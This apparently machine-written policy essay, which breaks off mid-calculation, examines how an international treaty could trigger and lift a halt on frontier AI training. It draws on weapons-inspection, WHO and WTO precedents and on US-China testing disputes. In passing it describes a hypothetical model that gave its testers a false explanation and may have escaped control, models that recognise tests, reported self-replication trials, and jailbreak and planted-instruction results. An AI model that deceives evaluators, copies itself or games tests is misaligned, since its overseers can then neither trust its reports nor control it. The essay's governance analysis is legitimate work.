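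An inquiry into who had leaked a document could not settle how the cylinders got there. The OPCW answered that question much more fully in January 2023, when its attribution team examined the rival explanations and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. By then the dispute had lasted nearly four years. Russia and Syria rejected the new report too.

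The Californian testers would probably also disagree about their model's false explanation. If the trigger authority published only the majority's view, a leaked dissent could do more damage than the disagreement justified. It would be safer to send signatories the finding together with the dissent and the majority's reasons for rejecting it.

### The removal of José Bustani

Governments that dislike an inspectorate's work can also try to remove its head. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997, and the members unanimously reappointed him in 2000 for a term ending in 2005. In early 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget, began campaigning for his removal, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there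 and weakened the case for war.

On 22 April 2002, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held a special session and dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, the votes of a third of the 145 members were enough to remove him.

Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The tribunal set his dismissal aside in July 2003, almost 15 months after it happened and four months after the invasion of Iraq. It held that member states could not remove the head of an international organisation at will, because that would leave the office open to political pressure. The tribunal awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 for moral injury, but he did not return to his job.

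A halt treaty could require governments that want to remove the director to state a specific cause and win their case before a tribunal, with the director staying in office until it rules. Otherwise a powerful state could remove a director who was about to make a halt finding and pay compensation later.

### What carries over to a halt treaty

In most of these cases, inspectors established the facts and governments drew the conclusions. That division helped inspectors keep their credibility, and 24 OPCW members voted against the decision that gave its secretariat the power to assign blame. But governments had also found it easier to do nothing when inspectors didn't name a culprit. A halt finding goes beyond reporting facts, so the trigger authority should expect attacks like those on the OPCW over Syria.

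Governments were also slow to act on findings they accepted.

| Accused state | Finding | First collective penalty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | IAEA Board, 1 April 1993 | UN sanctions, 14 October 2006 | 13 years and 6 months |
| Iran | IAEA Board, 24 September 2005 | UN sanctions, 23 December 2006 | 15 months |
| Syria | OPCW attribution team, 8 April 2020 | Loss of voting rights, 21 April 2021 | 12 months |

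Part of the delay allowed time for diplomacy, as with North Korea's freeze in 1994. A halt treaty would leave much less time for negotiation. The IAEA's Board took 15 months to report Iran under a rule that said it "shall" report but set no deadline, so the treaty would need to set a deadline in days for each step.

States acted most readily on findings when the evidence was physical and the accused state had no powerful protector. Plutonium samples convinced the IAEA's Board about North Korea, but China's reluctance kept the Security Council's first response mild. Iran, which had hidden its programme, lost its protectors' votes in 2006, and sanctions followed within the year. Russia's veto protected Syria in the Security Council, so Syria's opponents could penalise it only through the OPCW. There are too few cases to separate the effect of good evidence from that of weak protection, though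 Syria suggests that strong evidence is not enough when a protector has a veto.

At an AI company in California, the closest equivalent to a plutonium sample would be an unaltered copy of the model, along with complete logs. A second team could repeat the same test on that copy as often as it liked, which it couldn't do with a swab. But states can still disagree about what the same physical evidence shows, as they did over the two cylinders in Douma.

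### Where the comparison fails

Weapons inspectors have mostly avoided forecasts. They look for evidence of what has already happened, such as traces of uranium. In June 2025 the IAEA could document old breaches in Iran, but it did not claim to know whether Iran was about to build a bomb. Governments most wanted to know that, and turned to their own intelligence services for an answer. A halt finding is a forecast, so a trigger authority would have to answer the equivalent question itself, with a shorter record and weaker tests.

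The governments that voted against North Korea in 1993 gave up nothing themselves, whereas a general AI halt would also bind the governments that voted for it. Governments with their own AI laboratories would therefore demand better evidence than they did against North Korea or Syria. But a government that votes to halt its own companies is harder to accuse of using the finding to hurt a rival.

The strongest states have little experience of adverse findings by inspectors. None of the six countries on VCDNP's list is a permanent member of the Security Council. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five permanent members to accept IAEA inspections, though all of them have volunteered some sites. The closest precedent comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliged the United States and Russia to destroy their stockpiles by April 2012. Both admitted that they would miss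 the deadline, and in December 2011 the members voted by 101 to one, with Iran against, to let them finish late and report on their progress. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, but an AI treaty could not wait years for either superpower to stop training.

A halt finding should be easier for states to accept than the weapons inspectors' findings were. The inspectors accused states of breaking their promises, which gave those states and their allies a strong reason to deny it. A halt finding need not involve an accusation, since the Californian company might have followed every rule and still built a model that its staff could not control. The mild treatment of South Korea suggests that governments cooperate more readily when they can admit a problem without being labelled violators. Negotiators could therefore keep the halt finding separate from any penalty for breaking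 the treaty, so that the United States could accept the finding without admitting a violation.

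## Voting rules, vetoes and appeals

Even if the United States could accept a halt finding without admitting a violation, it would want to know who votes on the finding and whether a US vote could block it. Scholefield and colleagues don't specify how many institutes must agree. Existing treaties offer several models, which differ most in what happens when members disagree.

| Decision | Who decides | What it takes | If there is deadlock |
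|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA finding of non-compliance | Board of Governors (35 states) | A majority of those present and voting | No finding |
| OPCW decision on a matter of substance | Executive Council (41 states) | Two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes | No decision |
| OPCW challenge inspection | Any member state can demand one | No vote, but three-quarters of the council (31 votes) can stop it within 12 hours | The inspection goes ahead |
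| UN sanctions | Security Council (15 states) | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | No sanctions |
| WHO health emergency | Director-General | One person's decision, after expert advice | The Director-General still decides |
| WTO ruling | A panel, then the member governments | Nothing more, unless a party appeals or all the governments agree to reject it | The ruling takes effect |

Small differences in the wording of a voting rule can change the outcome. The IAEA counts only votes for or against, so abstentions make a finding easier to pass. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the OPCW's council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. That rule would require 24 votes on the IAEA's Board, and the Board's decisions against Iran in September 2005, June 2025 and September 2026 would all have failed.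 According to the OPCW's own summary, *Executive Council*, the council generally works by consensus, which gives hesitant members even more influence.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, which it can do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and the council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors. If both states sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote against the inspection to stop it. This rule would suit access to a laboratory better than a halt, because an unnecessary inspection does much less harm than an unnecessary halt. It is also largely untested, since no state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

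The WTO's rule is called "negative consensus". *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* identifies it as a major difference from GATT, the earlier trade system, in which a losing country could block a ruling by itself. In a halt treaty, negative consensus would let a finding stand as long as one government supported it. China could then keep American laboratories stopped even if every other signatory objected, although its own laboratories would have to stop too.

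The WHO leaves the decision to one person, its Director-General. Under the health regulations in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the Director-General first consults the country where the outbreak is. If they do not agree within 48 hours, the Director-General decides after hearing the views of a committee of experts. The country may address the committee but may not ask it to postpone its meeting.

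An outbreak of mpox, then called monkeypox, tested this rule in 2022. In June, committee members were against calling it an international emergency by 11 to three. By their next meeting, a month later, reported cases had risen from 3,040 to more than 16,000, and the committee was still against, by nine to six. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, declared an emergency anyway. He explained at a press conference that the committee only gives advice and that he had to act as "a tie-breaker" (WHO, 2022).

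Kupferschmidt reports in *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* the WHO's position that a committee without a consensus had given Tedros no advice to reject. He also quotes a critic, Clare Wenham, who thinks "governments need to trust that the process is the same each time". Waiting for consensus would have delayed the declaration while cases multiplied. A government that disagreed with Tedros could ignore his recommendations, but an official who stopped frontier training in several countries against the views of nine of 15 experts would meet far more resistance. If a halt treaty gives one person this power, it should specify what that person may do when the experts are divided.

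### Three institutes, one model

The voting rule also affects how often the trigger authority is right. Suppose American, British and Chinese institutes each test the Californian model. Each flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, the same invented rates as in the single-test example, and their errors are independent. If any one institute can trigger a halt, a dangerous model goes unhalted only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. If two must agree, it goes unhalted when at least two miss it, which happens 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.8% of the time.

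| Votes needed for a halt | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models halted | Dangerous models caught if one institute never votes for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 27.1% | 99% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 81% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

Requiring two votes catches more dangerous models and halts fewer harmless ones than relying on a single institute. Which of the three rules is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If one model in 100 is dangerous, requiring two votes is best when missing a dangerous model does between 11 and 891 times as much harm as halting a harmless one. Unanimity is better below that range, and letting any one institute trigger a halt is better above it.

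The last column shows what happens when one institute never votes for a halt, perhaps because its government wants to protect a company. When any one vote is enough, this has little effect. When two are needed, both of the other institutes have to detect the danger, and the share of dangerous models that they miss rises from 2.8% to 19%. When the vote must be unanimous, the institute has a veto, so no halt ever happens.

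A rival's institute might have the opposite bias. If the American institute never voted to halt an American model and the Chinese institute always did, the British institute would decide alone under the two-of-three rule, and the joint decision would have the same error rates as the British institute's vote.

The least realistic assumption is that the institutes err independently. The Network encourages its members to use common methods, which make results easier to compare but can lead every institute to miss the same dangers. If all three run the same test and the model has learned to recognise it, they will probably all miss the danger. Suppose the institutes give identical answers in half of all cases and err independently in the rest. The two-of-three rule then misses 6.4% of dangerous models and halts 6.4% of harmless ones, more than twice the earlier rates. If their answers were always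 identical, three institutes would be no more accurate than one.

A treaty could standardise how institutes record and report their results, while requiring each to design some tests of its own. Trials using models with planted flaws would also show how often the institutes missed the same flawed models.

### Would the United States and China sign without a veto?

Both countries have joined organisations that give them no veto. Each has a single vote when it sits on the OPCW's council, and each can lose a case at the WTO. But governments have other ways to refuse. The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. In July 2025 the United States rejected the latest amendments to the WHO's health regulations, partly on grounds of sovereignty. The American government would find it much harder to accept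 a binding power to stop American companies.

The United States might have little reason to veto a halt if the evidence of danger were overwhelming, because Americans would suffer from a loss of control too. But the evidence about the Californian model is ambiguous and the losses from stopping would be immediate, so a government could sincerely doubt the danger and veto the halt.

Negotiators could postpone the veto instead of removing it, starting with a 30-day emergency order like the one in the ISIA draft. If a majority of the council can extend the order, the United States needs allies to end the halt. If the United States and China can each veto an extension, either can end the halt alone, but only after a month of further testing and after other governments have seen the results. The second version offers less protection, but both countries are more likely to sign it. In either version,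 the treaty should bar the authority from issuing another 30-day order on the same evidence, since otherwise it could keep renewing the halt indefinitely.

A veto could also work only once. At the WTO, a country can block the first request for a panel to hear a complaint against it, but it cannot block the second on its own. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States objected on 24 November to Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs. A halt treaty could let the United States send a proposed extension back once for retesting, while training remains stopped.

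A recusal rule would bar a state from voting on a model built by one of its own companies, just as the accused state cannot vote on a challenge inspection. Under a limited recusal rule in the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions.

In a small group, recusal may achieve nothing. If the American institute steps aside and the treaty still requires two votes, the other two institutes must both agree, so they catch 81% of dangerous models, the same share as if the American institute had stayed and always voted no. A substitute, perhaps Japan's or Singapore's institute, would bring the figure back to 97.2%. Recusal also suits a pause of one model better than a general halt, because every state with a frontier laboratory has a stake in a general halt.

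Another possible compromise comes from the IAEA's Statute, which took effect once 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. No single power could therefore prevent the agency's creation. A halt treaty could similarly let two-thirds of all members extend a general halt, provided that they included either the United States or China. The United States could not then block an extension alone, and smaller states could not impose one on both powers. The United States might object that China could cast the deciding vote, but the extension would keep China's own laboratories closed too.

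This last rule seems the most promising for a general halt, if the first 30 days need no vote. If neither power would sign without a full veto, a veto over extensions would still be much better than one over the first order, because it would leave time to collect evidence before anyone could use the veto.

### Appeals

A state that cannot veto a halt will want to appeal it. Under WTO rules, only the countries in a dispute may appeal, and only on points of law. The appeal judges should finish within 60 days and must finish within 90.

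Under a halt treaty, a company's home state should be able to appeal against a pause of the company's model, and any state that has to stop training should be able to appeal against a general halt. Companies would want their own right of appeal, because a government might drop their case in return for something else. EU law lets a company challenge a European Commission decision against it, and a similar right would make sense for a pause of one model. Appeals against a general halt should probably go through governments, since otherwise every laboratory could bring its own case.

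The ways existing organisations settle disputes would suit a halt treaty poorly. The IAEA's Statute refers unresolved disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice, which usually takes years to decide a case. Under the WHO's regulations, a dispute between the organisation and a country goes to the Health Assembly, which is made up of all the member governments, so the appeal is political. A standing panel of judges and AI specialists, appointed by states before any case arises, would work better. Members from the appealing state should not hear its case. The WTO has a similar rule for the panel that first hears a dispute, which excludes citizens of the countries involved unless both sides agree.

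The panel would have to consider evidence as well as law, because the main dispute in California is whether the model deceived its testers. It could ask whether the evidence reasonably supports the finding and, if that is in doubt, order a retest by an institute that has not taken part. If it reassessed everything, it would become a second trigger authority, probably with less expertise than the first. The panel would also have to work faster than the WTO's judges, since 60 days is twice as long as the first pause. It might be able to rule within ten days on a pause and within 30 on a general halt.

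Training should stay stopped during the appeal. If an appeal lifted the halt, every company would file one, and the Californian model could keep working on its successor until the ruling. In the EU's courts, a decision stays in force while it is challenged unless a judge orders a suspension. At the WTO, a first ruling that is appealed doesn't take effect until the appeal is over.

The WTO's approach has worked very badly since the United States disabled the Appellate Body in 2019. The United States could do this alone because governments appoint the judges by consensus. A country that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing to a body with no judges. Negative consensus was meant to prevent such obstruction, but it did not apply to appointments.

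The WTO reports that in November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that governments start filling the empty seats on the WTO's Appellate Body, and the United States again refused. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but this helps only when both sides of a dispute have joined, and the United States has not.

The United States has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 in which it says the judges went beyond what governments had agreed. A trigger authority could provoke the same complaint by gradually widening the treaty's definition of loss of control. Allowing two-thirds of the signatories to overrule an interpretation would give a government with a good argument an alternative to disabling the appeal panel.

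The treaty should also keep the panel's seats filled. States could fill vacancies by majority vote or from a list agreed in advance, and judges could serve until they were replaced. If the panel still could not rule in time, the halt should continue until its normal expiry date. The United States would then gain nothing from an empty panel, and China could not use an empty panel to keep American laboratories closed indefinitely.

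Deadlines are also weak when both sides want more time. In China's case against Turkish measures on electric vehicles, the two countries have postponed the decision on a ruling from 28 July 2026 until 17 December, although the normal limit is 60 days. If both superpowers wanted to continue training, they could delay a halt in the same way unless the treaty prevented them from changing the deadlines.

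### Lifting a halt

The mpox emergency continued by default until Tedros ended it on 11 May 2023, nearly ten months after he declared it, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*. But the recommendations that came with it would expire after three months unless he extended them. The experts also found it easier to agree on continuing the emergency than on starting it. WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022) reports that the committee, which had been split in July, agreed by consensus in October that the emergency was not over.

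The default when a vote fails matters as much as the size of the majority. Suppose a council of 41 states decides by two-thirds of all its members, so any 14 states can block a decision by withholding their votes. Those 14 states can end a halt if the council has to vote to extend it, or keep it in force if the council has to vote to lift it.

There are good reasons to make lifting a halt harder than starting one. At the start, the authority has to act quickly on weak evidence, while a company that wants to resume can wait for a second round of tests. The company also has a strong incentive to produce a model that passes the tests, whether or not the company has fixed the problem.

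Suppose the Californian company retrains its model and the three institutes test it again with the same error rates. If two institutes must clear a model, 2.8% of dangerous models will get through. If all three must, only 0.1% will, but 27.1% of harmless models will stay paused. The treaty could therefore require two votes to start a pause and three to lift it, even though this would cause some unnecessary delay.

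That rule would give each institute a veto over ending a pause. A Chinese institute could keep an American company stopped permanently by never clearing its model, and Chinese laboratories would lose nothing if the pause covered only that model. If one institute refuses clearance and the other two are satisfied, a fourth could repeat the disputed test and settle the matter.

The treaty would also need to limit repeat attempts. If two votes were enough and a company could resubmit a dangerous model every month, the model would have about a 25% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, assuming independent errors each time. The company should have to show what it has changed before each new test, and the testers should take the earlier failures into account.

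A general halt could end one laboratory at a time, starting with those whose models the institutes had cleared. Laboratories in London and Shanghai might then resume work months before the Californian company whose model had caused the halt. This would make sense for safety, but American negotiators would probably insist that all the laboratories restart together.

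## Would China accept the finding?

Unless the Chinese laboratories have stopped, American negotiators cannot insist that every laboratory restart together. The Chinese laboratories will stop only if Beijing believes the finding, and China is not one of the Network's ten members. The three-institute examples assumed that a Chinese institute would test the Californian model alongside CAISI and UK AISI. China has a counterpart to those two bodies, but it is a very different kind of organisation.

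### China's counterpart institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* quotes it describing its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions abroad. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two research institutes under the industry ministry. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that its Chinese name means "network" and that its address and phone number are Tsinghua's.

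*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. Chinese officials would probably listen if such prominent scientists endorsed a halt finding, but the association could not commit the government. DigiChina also notes that one relevant body, the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, is not a member.

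Two members, the Shanghai laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, already test AI systems for risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published tests of leading models that companies had already released. The tests covered dangers including deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory concluded that no model had crossed its red lines, though some had reached its warning zone.

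The Chinese state reviews many models before the public can use them. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. But the reviewers concentrate on the model's output, especially about politics, and the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. So a Shanghai company would not have to submit a model that it used only to build the next one.

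### Why Beijing might refuse

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". A Network that excluded China and could stop training in Shanghai would closely fit that description. Beijing prefers bodies that it helps to design. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Li's proposed organization was mainly meant to promote cooperation and widen access to AI, so it would need very different powers to trigger a halt. Still, including China in the body that decides on a halt might largely meet its objection.

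Export controls are a harder problem. The 2023 initiative also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the best chip China may still buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. If these controls stayed in force during a six-month halt, American companies could stockpile better chips than their Chinese competitors and restart with a larger advantage. China could reasonably ask for a limit on new chips in both countries during the halt.

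Beijing may also suspect that safety warnings are meant to protect the American lead. Its foreign ministry regularly accuses Washington of overstretching the concept of national security to hold Chinese companies back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the AI talks with China, made that accusation easier to believe in November, when he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If Washington treats its lead as a safety measure, China has grounds to question whether a finding that preserves the lead is about safety.

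### American tests of Chinese models

CAISSI, then called CAISI, published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, as Trump's AI plan required. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

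These results are useful to anyone deciding which model to build on, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", in which "American AI dominates". The centre also counted how often models repeated Communist Party narratives. In December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* did the same, and found that this model, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. Censorship matters to users, but it is irrelevant to whether people can control a model. A treaty body that evaluated both together would give Beijing an easy reason to dismiss its findings on either.

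A more technical evaluation followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put DeepSeek's new model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about which tests to count, not about any particular measurement. When CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond, it got the same result.

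On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that the centre built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Keeping the test private stops companies from training for it, and the centre chose its tests before seeing the results, which guards against picking only those that favoured American models. But Chinese scientists cannot run PortBench themselves, so they have to take the larger gap on trust. If a halt finding about a Chinese model depended on a private American test, Beijing would have to trust that result too, with far more at stake.

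In July, the centre and UK AISI tested the cyber skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon after its launch. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) calls the work preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing software exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. On the 41 tasks involving the engine that runs code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20 successes. Lutnick again presented the result as proof of American leadership.

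These evaluations all took place after release, and none tested whether a model would try to escape its developer's control. However, when Chinese companies publish a model's weights, they give foreign testers fuller access to it than UK AISI normally gets to American models. The difficult cases would be Chinese models that are unreleased or whose weights companies decide not to publish.

### The distillation advisory

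On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, of copying American models on an industrial scale. The method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted since late 2024 and explained how the companies had disguised their requests.

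The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), but they accepted that the technique itself is legitimate and useful. China's embassy in Washington had denied similar charges in the spring. TechRadar quotes its statement that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

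The dispute would make it much harder to let Chinese testers examine the Californian model. To test it thoroughly, they would need to send it thousands of requests and read its raw reasoning, which is also the access needed to distil it. The company could limit the risk by keeping all the records on its own premises, but then the testers could not take home the evidence Beijing would want to check. Washington might also suspect the testers of exaggerating a danger to prolong their access.

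The American charge might even make Beijing more willing to accept a halt. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, stopping American training would slow them too, so they would lose less by also stopping. But Beijing denies the premise, so its negotiators could hardly use the argument.

### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials don't dismiss the danger itself. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that describes AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to take control from people. Keeping AI under human control at all times was already a goal of the 2023 initiative. Xi used almost the same words to Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*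 (2026).

Companies and senior officials have also shown some support. Concordia AI (2025), a Beijing AI safety organisation, reported that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments and that one of the country's seven top officials had warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI.

Scientists have gone furthest. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, senior Chinese and Western researchers agreed on red lines for AI, including one that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, whose Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute belongs to CnAISDA. At the next meeting, in Venice that September, the scientists proposed an international body that would get states to register models, disclose information about them and set tripwires. The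 Californian model, which does most of the research for its successor, would come close to the Beijing red line.

These texts make it harder for Beijing to call loss of control an American invention, but they don't commit China to stopping. Chinese officials could accept the danger in general and still reject a particular finding.

### The 2026 talks

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials recommend the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can read the paper too, and may share less as a result.

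The talks produced more definite results in September, when the two leaders met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent nevertheless said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models. Such an exchange would be the closest they have come to the work of a trigger authority.

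So far the two governments describe the talks differently. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list testing before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in any major military decision that uses AI, while Xinhua's account mentions human control only in general terms. These differences may be diplomatic habit, but a halt would require both governments to publish the same text.

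The alert channel also has no public threshold or staff, and neither government has explained what should follow an alert. In the Californian case, Washington would decide whether a false explanation from an AI model was serious enough to report. If it sent an alert, China would learn that something was wrong but would have no right to see the evidence.

### Would Washington accept a Chinese finding?

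Suppose CnAISDA's testers reported that the Californian model had escaped its company's control, and CAISSI disagreed. The US government would almost certainly reject the Chinese finding. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that his government would not allow measures to control or stifle AI. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed any "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the phrase as "robust regulation". Under either wording, he would not accept a foreign body that could stop American training. His government also voted against a UN panel whose only power was to write summaries.

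In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1, had copied itself in 50% of trials, and a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in 90%. They said this crossed a red line, but neither government stopped any AI development in response. There were good scientific reasons for caution, since the researchers had told the models to replicate and the copies ran on the same machine. But the team had tested both models in the same way and reported the worse result for the Chinese one. Findings like this are much harder to dismiss as propaganda because they include bad news about the tester's own country.

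The same reasoning offers some hope that China would accept an American finding about an American model. CAISSI would be reporting against its own government's interests, so Beijing would have little reason to think it had invented the danger to embarrass a rival. Beijing might still suspect that Washington wanted to halt development while the United States was ahead. The treaty could address that by letting CAISSI's finding stop the Californian company at once, but requiring Chinese testers to confirm it before laboratories in Shanghai had to stop.

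### The joint experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar dispute over measurement. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not come into force until 1990, largely because the United States doubted it could verify Soviet compliance. American experts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. The rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than an American one of the same size unless analysts corrected for the difference, and they disagreed about the correction.

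The United States preferred to measure the size of a nuclear explosion with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. They calculated the explosion's size from how fast the cable shortened. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements, which did not require foreign technicians at its test site.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. The two sides could then compare the cable readings with the seismic ones. In June 1990 they signed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December.

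The governments did not have to trust each other's experts, because each had its own people and instruments beside the other's bomb. Neither had to give up its preferred method before the experiment. Private scientists had helped prepare for it. In 1986, two years before the governments' experiment, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. The scientists' dialogues on AI could lead to official tests in a similar way.

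But everyone in 1988 agreed on what a kiloton was, and there is no comparable unit for how close an AI is to escaping human control. Unlike a bomb, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A joint AI experiment could establish whether American and Chinese testers get the same results from the same model, but it could not guarantee that those results predict the model's behaviour elsewhere.

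### Four ways to reach a joint finding

| Design | Why Beijing might accept it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| China joins the Network | It gets a seat and helps to write the methods | The Network has no binding powers, and its members may withhold sensitive results |
| American and Chinese institutes must reach the same finding separately | It can rely on its own testers | Either government can prevent a finding |
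| Both institutes run tests that they have agreed on together | Each side sees the measurement for itself | A company may train its model to pass tests it knows |
| A third country hosts the tests | Neither rival controls the laboratory | No company is likely to send it the weights of its best model |

Membership of the Network would be the simplest option to arrange, and China's scientists could immediately contribute to its guidance on testing. But membership would not get them into the Californian laboratory. Existing members might also share less with one another once China had joined.

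Separate findings would be the most convincing if they agreed. With the invented error rates used earlier, requiring two independent institutes to both find danger would catch 81% of dangerous models and halt only 1% of harmless ones. But this requirement would in effect give each government a veto, and the evidence an institute needs would still be in the other country.

Agreed tests are closest to the 1988 experiment, and the DeepSeek V4 Pro case suggests they could work, since DeepSeek and CAISI got the same result when they ran the same test. Each institute could also write a secret set of questions to stop companies from preparing for them. Singapore, which has brought American and Chinese researchers together before, could keep both sets until the day of the test. It would hold only the questions, so the model could stay in California.

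For a general halt, the best combination is probably agreed tests plus a few secret ones, run by both institutes on the company's premises with observers from a third country. If the institutes still disagreed, the voting rules would have to settle it. Chinese and American testers would also need visas for each other's countries. Either government could stop the testing by refusing them, so the treaty should count a refusal as blocked access.

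### A test both countries could run now

Even without a treaty, the two countries could find out whether their institutes would agree. OpenAI and DeepSeek have both published the weights of some models, so testers could begin with one from each company without asking anyone for access or exposing trade secrets. CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could each test both models and publish their results on the same day.

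The results would show whether either institute was harder on the other country's model. Suppose each gives both models the same 400 cyber tasks. The Chinese institute reports success rates of 55% for the American model and 40% for the Chinese one, while the American institute reports 45% and 50%. The Chinese institute's score is ten points higher for the American model and ten points lower for the Chinese one, a total difference of 20 points. With success rates near 50%, the standard error of each score is

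√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025,

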